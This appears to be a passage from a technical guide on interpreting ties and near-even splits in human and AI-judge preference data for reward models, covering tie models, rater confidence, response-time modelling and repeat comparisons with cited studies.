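| Davidson, k = 0.65 | 2 | 72.8% | 17.4% | 9.8% | 88.1% |

A tie is stronger evidence of closeness in the Rao-Kupper model, where it is 2.3 times as likely at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 2, than in Davidson's model, where it is only 1.4 times as likely. The last column matters if you plan to discard ties and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the remaining votes. When the true gap is 2, those votes give the correct gap under Davidson's model but about 2.4 under the Rao-Kupper model, where raters declare ties in many close comparisons that would otherwise have gone to B.

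The Rao-Kupper model also partly makes up for the missing unit described in the previous section. The log odds that a rater chooses A rather than either other answer are g − t, and those for B are −g − t. At a gap of 2 in the table, these are 1.5 and −2.5, and solving the two equations gives g = 2 and t = 0.5. The gap is therefore four times the smallest difference the rater reports. This ratio doesn't depend on the temperature, which divides both numbers. Davidson's k measures how common ties are, so the gap can't be measured against it in the same way.

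This measure is less useful when the votes split evenly. If A and B get the same number of votes, both models estimate a gap of zero, whether zero or eighty other raters called a tie. The tie rate then reflects only the tie parameter.

### Closeness and readiness to say "tie"

The tie rate depends on both how close the responses are and how readily the rater calls a tie. A cautious rater with a threshold of 1.1 ties half the time when the responses are equal, which is the rate Chen and colleagues assumed when they trained language models on ties. When the responses differ by 2, this rater still ties 24.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as a rater with a threshold of 0.5 does when the responses are equal.

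If each rater voted hundreds of times on the same pair, their other answers would show the difference. The cautious rater would choose A 71% of the time and B 4% of the time, while the second rater would choose each equally often. But real pairs get only a handful of votes, usually from different people. A model with one tie parameter for all raters will therefore tend to rate pairs that happened to go to cautious raters as closer than they are.

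One remedy is to replace t with a separate threshold for each rater, estimated from all the pairs that person judged. A tie is then stronger evidence of a small gap when it comes from someone who rarely ties. A rater with a threshold of 2 ties on 76% of equal pairs and is only 1.6 times as likely to tie at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 2. For the rater with a threshold of 0.5, the ratio is 2.3.

Rater-specific thresholds work only if the raters' assignments overlap or are random. Otherwise, someone who ties a lot may just have been sent a lot of close pairs. The thresholds also don't account for people who click "tie" without reading. Even the cautious rater with a threshold of 1.1 should tie only about 5% of the time at a gap of 4. A rater who ties on a fifth of such obvious pairs is probably careless, so the model needs a lapse rate for ties. Control pairs, which a later section covers, can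 measure that rate.

Ameli and colleagues found that a single tie parameter fits Arena votes badly. Their data had 1.37 million comparisons among 129 chatbots, and 20.4% were ties. The standard versions of both models missed the observed ties by more than 10%. Giving each pair of chatbots its own threshold would have added 3,455 parameters, so they built each pair's threshold from contributions by its two chatbots, which cut the error by two orders of magnitude. The result shows that ties depend on more than the gap between two scores, but it doesn't directly test rater-specific thresholds, because these thresholds vary by chatbot.

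In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) model an AI judge that lists how two texts differ. The chance that the judge mentions a feature, such as years of experience in a cover letter, rises with the gap between the texts on that feature. It also depends on the judge's baseline tendency to mention the feature, which they estimate for each one. The same approach could separate each rater's baseline tendency to name a winner from how close the two responses are.

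### Why Arena users call a draw

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined what users mean when they call a draw between two chatbots. Rating systems from chess treat a draw as a sign that the players are equally strong, so they lower the higher rating and raise the lower one. Tang and colleagues suspected that draws depend more on the question than on the chatbots. They used three public datasets, with 106,000 votes on 55 text chatbots, 24,000 on 13 search agents and 30,000 on 17 models that accept images. Draws made up roughly 30 to 40% of the votes in each.

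In the first experiment, they went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. They tested four rating systems with and without the updates for draws. Skipping those updates raised accuracy by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the system, even though the test still included draws. With Bradley-Terry ratings on the search data, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The gains were small but appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the benefit did not come from using less data. Predictions of the draws themselves also improved.

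For the second experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the queries in 3,000 of the text votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of votes on other queries were draws, about 48% of votes on the very easy ones would be. The most subjective queries produced fewer draws than usual, and the other ratings made no significant difference.

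The gap between two chatbots' ratings hardly affected how often people voted for a draw. Across all 106,000 text votes, the draw rate stayed about the same except in the most unequal tenth of matchups, where draws were 4% to 11% less likely than elsewhere.

Tang and colleagues conclude that most draws do not show that two chatbots are equally capable. The evidence supports this, but a reward model scores responses, and a draw may still be an accurate label for two responses. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, a strong chatbot and a weak one will both answer Canberra, and a user who calls a draw is right. Suppose the strong chatbot gets 99% of easy questions right and the weak one 95%. If their errors are independent, both will be right about 94% of the time. On hard questions, they might score 60% and 30%, and both would be right only 18% of the time. Unequal chatbots would therefore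 draw often on easy questions, and those draws would reflect genuine indifference between the responses.

The reason for ignoring draws when ranking chatbots therefore doesn't apply to discarding ties when training a reward model. A draw on the Canberra question misleads a ranking because it counts as a comparison of the two chatbots in general, but in reward-model data it is a correct label for those two responses.

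Carelessness could produce some of the same pattern. People trying out the site may type "hello" and click "draw" without reading either reply, which would raise the draw rate on easy queries. Tang and colleagues did not use repeat votes or reading times, so their results can't show how many draws were considered judgments. The difficulty ratings also come from a single AI model.

### Ties from AI judges

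How often an AI judge calls a tie can vary greatly with the prompt. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open-weight models compare 13,952 pairs of arguments from online debates and answer "A", "B" or "Tie". Of the three prompts they tried, one only asked the question, one added an example of each answer, and one listed criteria to think through. The table shows how often five of the models called a tie on logical quality. Crowdworkers judging the same pairs called a tie 14.4% of the time.

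| Judge | Question only | With examples | With criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 1.0% | 92.1% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 50.7% | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.9% | 20.1% | 7.3% |
| Command-R-104B | 12.4% | 28.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama-70B | 2.5% | 3.8% | 1.0% |

The arguments were the same under every prompt, so how evenly matched they were can't explain these swings. When the examples stopped Mistral-7B from calling ties, it chose the second argument 95% of the time, which suggests that many of its ties came from an inability to compare the arguments. It also gave identical answers in all three runs of each prompt, so a consistency check would have missed the problem. Examples made some of the larger models call more ties. Llama-70B with examples agreed best with the crowdworkers, on 53% of comparisons, although it called ties far less often than they did. A humanlike tie rate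 is therefore a poor guide to an AI judge's quality. The human rate isn't a reliable standard either, since only one person judged each pair.

A tie rate can also look reasonable when the ties fall on the wrong pairs. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied prompts that tell judges to ignore citations and similar formatting. Such prompts address a real bias. Without them, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time in one set of pairs whose two versions had the same content, where a tie is the right answer.

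Zhao and colleagues then tried 100 pairs in which both final answers were correct but one response left out or weakened a step in its supporting evidence. Two human annotators agreed on the better response in 91 of them. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called ties in 28.5% of its judgments and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 21.0%. With an even stricter prompt, which the researchers meant as a stress test, GPT-5.5 chose the better response only 2% of the time. The prompts hid differences that the annotators could see, but a test on obvious errors would have missed this, because the judges still picked the correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time.

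On another set, where people also mostly called ties, the judges' ties were reasonable. An AI judge's tie can reflect equal content, a borderline case or a difference that its instructions led it to ignore, and Zhao and colleagues needed human labels to tell which. They recovered most of the lost judgments by having the judge first rewrite each response as a plain record of its answer and supporting steps, then compare the records. With this method, the three commercial judges chose the better response at least 97% of the time, at five to six times the cost. The first step does part of the judging, however, because it notes missing support.

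Some AI "ties" are inferred from a judge's scores or inconsistent choices. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored responses one at a time gave identical scores to 66.5% of pairs. When GPT-5 saw two responses together and was allowed to answer "TIE", it almost always picked one response over the other, so many of the identical scores came from coarse scoring. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) instead counts a tie when the judge reverses its choice after the two passages swap places. By that definition, judges of search results tied on about 24% to more than 45% of pairs, and more often when the passages were closer in relevance. These ties therefore carry some information about closeness, but they also reflect any bias toward one position. Datasets should record the kind of each tie, because only a declared tie means the judge called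 the two responses equal.

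## Ask how sure raters are and record how long they take

A vote records which option a rater picked, but not how much better they thought it was or how sure they were. Two simple additions to the form recover some of this information: a question about how strong or how sure the preference is, and a background timer. Either can help explain a near-even split, but both are easy to misread.

### Strength and confidence

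Raters can report the strength of a preference ("much better"), which is how large they think the gap between the responses is, and their confidence ("I am sure"), which is how likely they think it is that they chose the better response. The two usually rise together, because people seldom pick the worse response when the gap is large.

A rater's confidence doesn't always match the strength of the preference. Suppose a rater who knows a little code compares the two backup scripts and suspects that the second deletes the original folder without checking the copy. That would make the first script much better, but the rater is only about 70% sure of having read the line correctly. The same rater then compares two correct answers about Canberra, one of which has a typo, and is certain of a slight preference for the one without it.

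One way to make this precise is to treat the rater's belief about the gap as a normal distribution. Its mean is the strength of the preference, and

confidence = Φ(mean / standard deviation).

If the rater's expected gap between the scripts has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 6, confidence is Φ(0.5), or 69%. For the Canberra answers, a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give Φ(2), or 98%. The rater expects a gap fifteen times larger between the scripts but is much less sure which script is better.

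On a near-even pair, the combination of the two answers suggests what to look for, provided the raters were paying attention:

| What raters on both sides report | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Slightly better, sure | Near indifference |
| Slightly better, unsure | Indifference, or a hidden difference nobody has found |
| Much better, sure | Firm disagreement |
| Much better, unsure | A suspected hidden difference, which an expert should check |

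Many collection forms ask how strong a preference is but not how confident the rater is in it. MultiPref's raters call each preference "slight" or "clear", or declare a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Some older scales mixed strength with confidence. When Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023, the lowest step was "negligibly better/unsure", so a rater who was certain that two answers were equal gave the same reply as one who had no idea. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) asked only about confidence in *PADMÉ*. Their annotators had to pick a winner and then mark the choice as a guess, a leaning or a certainty.

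Averaging loses much of the information that a strength scale adds. If "much better" counts as 2 and "slightly better" as 1, with a minus sign when the rater prefers B, then five raters at +2 and five at −2 average zero, and so do five at +1 and five at −1. The first set of answers suggests firm disagreement and the second suggests something close to indifference, so a project should keep the individual answers. It should also be wary of comparing them across people, since raters may use "much" and "slightly" differently.

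### Calibration without a right answer

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. A preference has no such outcome to check against, so a project has to decide what makes a rater's choice correct. It can use any of three standards, and each needs its own wording of the confidence question.

| Yardstick | What to ask the rater | Main weakness |
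|---|---|---|
| The rater's own later answer | How likely are you to choose the same response again? | A rater who misses the same flaw twice looks reliable |
| Other raters | How likely is another rater to choose the same response? | A popular mistake counts as correct |
| Experts | How likely is an expert to choose the same response? | On matters of taste, experts have no special authority |

The wording of the confidence question matters most when raters are split almost evenly on a pair. Someone who always prefers short answers can be almost certain they would choose the 53-word answer about necklaces again, but should still expect only half of the other raters to agree. If the form just asks "How sure are you?", we can't tell whether the rater means they would make the same choice again or that others would agree with it.

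A rater's confidence can be compared with how other raters vote. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which is about AI judges, defines the target as the share of a population that prefers a response. If m raters are drawn at random and the true share is p, the observed share has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. On an evenly divided pair, the standard error is 25 percentage points with four raters and 5 with a hundred. The normal number of raters is therefore far too small to check confidence against the votes on one pair, but pooling many pairs works.

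To build a calibration table, a project asks raters how sure they are of each forced choice, as a percentage from 50 to 100. It then sorts the judgments into bands by that percentage and calculates what share of each band matched a reference answer. The invented figures below describe one rater with 50 judgments in each band. The project compared every judgment with three reference answers: the rater's own answer a week later, the vote of one other rater picked at random, and an expert's choice.

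| Average stated confidence | Same answer a week later | Other rater agreed | Expert agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 28 of 50 (56%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| 70% | 35 of 50 (70%) | 31 of 50 (62%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| 85% | 42 of 50 (84%) | 36 of 50 (72%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| 98% | 48 of 50 (96%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |

This rater predicts their own later answers very well, with an average gap of 1 point between stated confidence and the share that matched. The average gap is 10 points against other raters and 18 against experts. If the pairs are about code, the gap with experts suggests that the rater is confidently missing things, but if they are about tone, the experts may just prefer different answers. With 50 judgments in a confidence band, each share has a margin of error of up to 14 points either way, so the small gaps could be due to chance.

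A rater who says "75%" every time and matches the yardstick 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but those answers can't help sort one pair from another. Confidence answers are useful for sorting only if the share of labels that match the yardstick rises from each confidence band to the next. This is also the only check available for a scale of words, since "leaning" doesn't correspond to any particular percentage.

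### Whether sure raters agree more

Chang and colleagues' data pass this weaker check. Six annotators, all software engineers or computer science researchers at one company, compared records of AI agents serving customers. They worked in two panels of three, and each panel judged 75 pairs on a stated criterion, such as friendliness. Matching up every two annotators who judged the same pair gives 450 comparisons between people:

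| Confidence of the two annotators | Agreed on the winner |
|---|---|
| Both certain | 137 of 176 (78%) |
| At least one not certain | 167 of 274 (61%) |
| All | 304 of 450 (68%) |

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three annotators were certain, and 0.270 on the other 109. Annotators clearly agreed more when they were certain, but certainty was far from a guarantee of agreement, since two people who both said they were certain still disagreed more than a fifth of the time. Some of the difference in alpha must also come from easy pairs, where everyone is certain and agrees, rather than from annotators knowing how reliable they are.

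In the same study, each pair had an intended winner, because the researchers had instructed the agent to behave better in one record than in the other. An AI judge rejected 36 of the 150 pairs after preferring the intended loser. A majority of annotators chose the intended winner on only 14 of those 36 pairs, compared with 96 of the other 114. Yet their average confidence was 1.49 on the scale from 0 to 2 in both groups, so it did not distinguish the rejected pairs from the rest. The instructions may have failed on the 36 pairs and the annotators may have been rightly sure of it, or the annotators may have been confidently wrong.

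*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) compares raters' answers with their own answers three days later, using strength of preference instead of confidence. The researchers counted how often the same response won both times. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the 75 comparisons were independent.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Share | Range |
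|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Either | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

We can conclude very little from this sample about the difference between strong and slight preferences. If strength made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of 15 points or more about one time in six. The true uncertainty is even larger, because the comparisons came from only ten people, all of whom had chosen to come back.

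The 58.6% repeat rate is well above chance. Someone answering at random, with the main data's tie rate of about 18%, would choose the same side again only about 41% of the time, because a switch from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a change. An AI model had selected the pairs for substantial differences, so the retest provides little evidence about responses that are nearly equal.

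The researchers tested their reward models only on "much better" pairs, which left 291 of 673 pairs with a winner. This makes the test cleaner but removes the comparisons where indifference is hardest to tell from noise.

### Why close choices take longer

Asking about confidence relies on raters knowing their own minds. Timing them does not. Psychologists' standard account of how choices relate to decision times is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a rater's leaning as a point moving along a line. Take a choice between A and B:

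1. The point starts at zero, halfway between the two answers.
2. Evidence pushes it toward A or B. The average push per second is the drift, v, which grows with the gap the rater perceives and is zero if the responses seem equal.
3. Random noise, whose size the model fixes at one unit, jostles the point along the way, so it can wander in the wrong direction.
4. The rater answers A when the point reaches +a, or B when it reaches −a. The distance a is the rater's caution, since a more distant boundary takes more evidence to reach.

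Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that follow from this:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av), or a² when v = 0.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The choice formula is the Bradley-Terry model with log odds of 2av, so greater caution has the same effect on votes as a lower temperature. The second formula is the new part. A careful rater with no preference takes a while to decide, because noise alone has to carry the point to a boundary. A hasty rater's boundary is so close that almost any noise is enough to reach it.

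The invented cases below use seconds and leave out the time spent reading.

| Raters | Caution, a | Drift, v | Share choosing A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no gap | 3 | 0 | 50% | 9.0 |
| Careful, trivial gap | 3 | 0.033 | 55% | 9.0 |
| Careful, large gap | 3 | 1 | 99.8% | 3.0 |
| Careless, large gap | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 0.01 |
| Careful, half firmly for A and half for B | 3 | +1 or −1 | 50% | 3.0 |

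In the model, careful raters facing a trivial gap between the options and careless raters facing a gap thirty times larger both choose A 55% of the time, but the careful raters take about 900 times as long. Response time can therefore help separate near-even splits caused by indifference, which are slow, from those caused by carelessness.

We can solve for caution (a) and drift (v) separately if we know both the vote share and the mean time, but not from votes alone. Suppose A gets 90% of the votes on a pair and decisions take 4 seconds on average. The log odds are 2.2, so av is 1.1. Dividing the margin of victory (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8) by the mean time gives v/a, which is 0.2. Drift is therefore 0.47 and caution is 2.3. With the same vote share but a mean time of 1 second, drift would be twice as large and caution half as large. If raters are all alike and split exactly evenly, the mean time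 is their caution squared.

Raters can also split evenly because they have strong, opposed preferences, as in the last row of the table. These raters decide faster than indifferent ones, so their split could be mistaken for mild carelessness. Repeating the pair, as described earlier, would distinguish disagreement from carelessness.

Timing is even less help with hidden differences. In Xing's attention-scaled model, low attention shrinks the effect of a gap on the votes. In drift-diffusion terms, this can happen because a rater stops too early (low caution and a fast answer) or because the rater looks carefully but finds nothing, since the flaw is hard to see (low drift and a slow answer). A careful rater who misses the unsafe deletion in the backup script looks exactly like a careful rater comparing two equally good scripts. Xing recommends using response times to tell a near-tie from a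 large gap the rater failed to resolve, but the model supports this only for raters who failed because they hurried.

Decision times also can't separate a zero gap from a tiny one. When av is small, the mean time is about a² × (1 − (av)²/3), which barely changes as the gap grows from zero. In the table, the trivial gap shortens decisions by only 0.3%.

### Times and gaps in a perceptual task

Xing tested the link between gaps and response times on data from an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, who set the true gap themselves. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, with gaps from zero to three steps. Average response time was 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap, a drop that the drift-diffusion model predicts.

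Xing then measured how much information choices and response times each carried, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, so it adds information the choice lacks, but a single response time is a very weak clue. A project would need many timed judgments of a pair, or a statistical model that pools pairs, to learn much from response times about any one near-even split.

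People also varied widely in how sensitive they were to the gap. The slope linking the gap to the log odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. At a gap of one step, those slopes correspond to about 61% and 94% correct, so one participant would easily detect a difference that the other would barely notice.

In the eye-tracking data, at a given gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about the same increase as for one step in quality. Xing points out that causation could run either way, since people may look longer at whatever they are about to choose.

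These results all come from comparing bars, a task that has a right answer and takes a second or two. They may not hold for comparing two pages of advice.

### Training a reward model on response times

Several recent methods feed times into training, but most of the evidence for them comes from simulated raters. Sawarni and colleagues start from an identity in the drift-diffusion model. With caution fixed at 1, and a vote Y scored +1 for A and −1 for B,

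reward gap = average Y / average decision time.

The obvious approach is to predict the average time t for each pair and choose the gap r that minimizes (Y − r × t)². Its weakness is that any error in t passes straight into r. Their 2025 loss adds a correction that uses the observed time T and a rough first estimate of the gap, r₀:

loss = (Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)².

Suppose the true gap is 0.8, which makes the true average time 0.83. If the predicted time is 10% too high, the simple loss gives a gap of 0.73, about 9% too low. With the correction and a first estimate that is 10% too low, the loss gives 0.793, less than 1% off, because the two errors multiply instead of adding. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

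In Sawarni and colleagues' experiments, the corrected loss beat both the simple version and training on votes alone. One experiment used images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about half a million AI-generated pictures. The votes and response times, however, came from a reward model and the drift-diffusion formulas, so the simulated raters behaved exactly as the method assumes.

Response times also help mostly with lopsided pairs, where nearly all votes go one way and provide little information about the size of the gap. For linear reward models, the paper's variance formulas imply that using times reduces the number of labels needed by more than 80% if every pair splits 98 to 2, but by only about 3% if every pair splits 60 to 40. For near-even pairs, times are more useful for diagnosing what the raters were doing than for estimating the gap more precisely.

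In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all raters want the same thing. If 55% of raters mildly prefer A (drift 0.5), 45% strongly prefer B (drift −1.5), and everyone has a caution of 2, A gets 49% of the votes. But the average drift is −0.4, which clearly favors B. Response times reveal the difference in strength, because B's supporters decide in about 1.3 seconds and A's in about 3. Echenique and colleagues weight each vote according to its response time so that the weighted votes average out to the mean drift, even if every rater is anonymous and votes once.

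They tried the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one up to a year later. They wanted to estimate how the average person weighs money against delay. The estimate from choices alone was already close, at about 6.5 degrees from the target direction, and adding response times reduced the error to about 3.6 degrees.

The method assumes that all raters are equally cautious, which is a problem for detecting carelessness because careless raters have very little caution. It also gives most weight to the fastest responses when estimating this shared level of caution. A modest number of random instant clicks could therefore make the whole pool look hasty, so a project would need to remove them beforehand. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) adds drift-diffusion times to preference labels for models that must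 adapt to new types of people, and it also fixes one boundary for everyone.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a much weaker assumption, which is that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons. It sorts one rater's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score differences. Because the method uses only the order, one very long pause has little effect. For a comparison with no usable time, it uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

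In simulations with up to 50 training comparisons, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model's full-data performance with 61% to 83% of the data. The simulated raters came in five groups that worked at very different speeds. With drift-diffusion raters, ranking response times within each group raised accuracy from 76.3% with votes alone to 77.7%, while ranking everyone's times together lowered it to 69.9%.

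Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a test on real labels from MultiPref, which records how long each annotation took. They ranked times within each rater and within bands of similar text length. They then compared these rankings with other signals of preference strength, using RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model test described earlier.

| Signal used to rank preferences by strength | RewardBench 2 score |
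|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Annotation time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Annotation time did no better than a random order. Stated strength gained 0.6 points over Bradley-Terry, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.41), partly because a third of comparisons could not be paired with one to which the same rater had given a different strength. Agreement gained 3 points, but it uses all four raters' opinions, while the Bradley-Terry model used one vote per pair, so it costs four times as much to collect. The method also discards ties, which made up 26% of the annotations and include many of the pairs that matter most here.

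### What else the timer measures

Decision times may still be useful for text despite the MultiPref result. MultiPref timed the whole annotation, during which raters also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave reasons. A rater with a strong preference may well have taken longer because they wrote more.

Reading time is a problem even on a simpler form. Drift-diffusion researchers split a response time into the decision itself and a "non-decision time" for taking in the options. They often treat non-decision time as constant for pictures, but for text it depends on what the rater has to read. The two answers about necklaces total 409 words, which take 102 seconds to read at 240 words a minute and 123 seconds at 200. That difference of about 20 seconds between raters is roughly 25 times the whole effect of the gap in the perceptual task. Reading time also varies between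 pairs, because long answers take longer to compare whether or not they are close in quality.

Distractions can only lengthen recorded times. A rater who answers the phone halfway through a comparison appears to have found the choice hard. Median times are therefore safer than means, and a timer that pauses when the rater switches to another window is safer still.

The main obstacle is that almost nobody has the right data. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets do not yet log response times. MultiPref does, but its times include everything else on the form as well as the choice. Platforms could easily fix this by recording when the responses appeared, when the rater first chose one, and when the rater submitted the form. They should store the rater's identity and the length of both responses with each time, so that analysts can compare a judgment with the same person's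 usual pace on texts of that length.

Until such data exist, the shortest times are the most trustworthy. A rater who chooses between the necklace answers after five seconds would have had to read almost 5,000 words a minute to finish both. An obvious flaw in the opening line can justify a quick verdict, but a pair that splits raters evenly is unlikely to have one, so several impossibly fast votes on such a pair are good evidence of carelessness. Slow votes are only weak evidence of care, because the rater may have been doing something else.

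## Repeat comparisons and insert control pairs

When raters judge a near-even pair a second time and mostly repeat their first choices, this suggests that they firmly disagree with each other. If they often switch, the cause could be indifference, carelessness or a difference that is hard to see. Control pairs with known answers help narrow down the cause.

### The arithmetic of asking twice

Suppose every rater prefers one of the two responses, but each answer has a probability s of coming out as the opposite, perhaps because the rater misread something or clicked the wrong button. A rater's two answers match if neither one swaps or both do:

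self-agreement = (1 − s)² + s², which gives s = (1 − √(2 × self-agreement − 1)) / 2.

If raters give the same answer on 75% of repeated comparisons, s is about 0.146, so roughly one answer in seven is the opposite of what the rater prefers.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, use s to correct vote shares:

true share = (observed share − s) / (1 − 2s).

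When s is 0.146, the formula corrects an observed share of 60% to about 64%. Swapped answers move shares toward 50%, and the formula reverses that shift. An observed share of exactly 50% stays the same whatever s is.

The value of s can differ between groups of raters. In one of the surveys, where people chose between news articles, Clayton and colleagues found self-agreement of 66% among people aged 18 to 24 and 86% among those 55 or older. If 80% of each group truly preferred article A, it would get about 67% of the younger group's votes and 75% of the older group's. Researchers could easily mistake that gap for a difference in taste, so Clayton and colleagues recommend estimating s separately for each group.

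### The correction assumes nobody is indifferent

Self-agreement would also be 75% if half the raters had a firm preference and never slipped, while the other half valued the responses equally and picked at random. The firm half would repeat all their answers and the others would repeat half of theirs, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

| | Everyone has a preference, 14.6% of answers swap | Half are firm, half flip coins |
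|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Observed share choosing A | 60% | 60% |
| Raters who prefer A | 64% | 35% |
| Raters who prefer B | 36% | 15% |
| Indifferent raters | 0% | 50% |

Applying the correction to the second group would assign a preference to every indifferent rater. Clayton and colleagues discuss a related problem in their appendix. Economists often assume that people choose whichever option they value more at that moment, and that these values fluctuate randomly. Clayton and colleagues advise against the correction if people choose this way and make no separate slips. They mostly reject this account for surveys like theirs, because people in experiments break its rules when stakes are low and choices are hard.

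The caveat matters more for reward models, because one standard derivation of the Bradley-Terry model makes this assumption. Under it, wavering is a sign that the reward gap is small, and correcting the votes before training would make small gaps look larger than they are.

More repeats can distinguish the two explanations, but a third showing isn't enough. On an evenly split pair, 62.5% of raters would give the same answer all three times under either explanation. With four showings, 9.4% of raters would split their answers two and two if everyone had a preference, compared with 18.8% if half of them were flipping coins. About a hundred raters are enough to make that difference more than twice its standard error.

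### How often people change their answers

Clayton and colleagues ran thirteen conjoint surveys with 9,472 people. In a conjoint survey, people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates or housing developments, with randomly chosen attributes listed in a table. When the researchers reran eight published studies, they asked people five of these questions and then repeated the first with left and right reversed. Self-agreement ranged from 73.0% to 80.7% and averaged 77%, even though the repeat came only moments later and the researchers had dropped anyone who failed an attention check. Nobody in any of the surveys reported noticing the repeat.

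Raters might be more likely to notice a repeated chatbot answer than a repeated table of attributes, since distinctive writing is easier to remember. In the small three-day retest of chatbot responses described earlier, 68% of the preferences stayed the same.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, looked for the cause of these changes in 59 surveys. In the 53 that repeated a question, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. The researchers rewrote four questions from a national election survey to fix known faults, such as asking two things at once, but none of the rewrites significantly changed how often people switched answers.

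They then tried to remove doubt about the preference itself. In one experiment, people read that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and that they knew nothing else about the candidates, then voted for four separate offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of people voted for B at least once. Across eight versions, an average of 50.5% departed from the best strategy, even though some versions checked that people had understood the instructions. Jenke and King suggest the explanation is probability matching, a well-documented habit of choosing an option about as often as one believes it is better.

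This experiment is weaker evidence about preference labels than it looks, because people who split four votes may be deliberately spreading their risk rather than changing an answer without noticing. Still, it suggests how uncertainty could lower self-agreement. A rater who is 75% sure that the first backup script is better, and who therefore chooses it 75% of the time, would repeat only 62.5% of answers. That rater could look nearly indifferent despite suspecting a large gap between the scripts.

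Jenke and King also considered approximate indifference, where the options are so close that a small fluctuation can reverse the choice. They report in their appendix that 506 people chose between candidates with six listed attributes. Answers changed more often when the candidates shared more attributes, as expected under approximate indifference. But about 20% of people still changed their answer when all six attributes differed, and the researchers conclude that much of the instability is unrelated to preference strength.

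That conclusion goes too far, because two candidates can differ on everything and still be hard to choose between. Someone might like one candidate's party and the other's education and personal qualities. A better test needs pairs where nearly everyone has a strong preference, and a study of kidney transplants includes some such pairs.

### The kidney-allocation study

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. The larger of the paper's two studies showed these six pairs twice per session, and its analysis covers 52 people.

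For each repeated pair, the researchers measured stability, meaning how often a person made their own more common choice. They report that people changed their answers on contested pairs about 10% to 18% of the time. On the three contested pairs in the larger study, the range was 12% to 14%.

These numbers can't be compared directly with the lower-looking consistency in the surveys, where 25% of repeat answers differed, because they measure how often a person departs from their usual choice. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time can depart from it on either of two showings, so their two answers match less than 86% of the time. Allowing for the spread between people, the larger study's results imply self-agreement of roughly 80% on contested pairs, close to what Clayton and colleagues found.

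One of the contested pairs split 53 to 47 over all the answers. That split alone doesn't show whether people were indifferent between the two patients or had opposed preferences. Stability on this pair averaged 86%, while people choosing at random would have averaged only about 59% over 20 showings (above 50% because one answer usually comes out ahead by luck). Most of these people therefore had a preference, and the even split came largely from opposed preferences canceling out.

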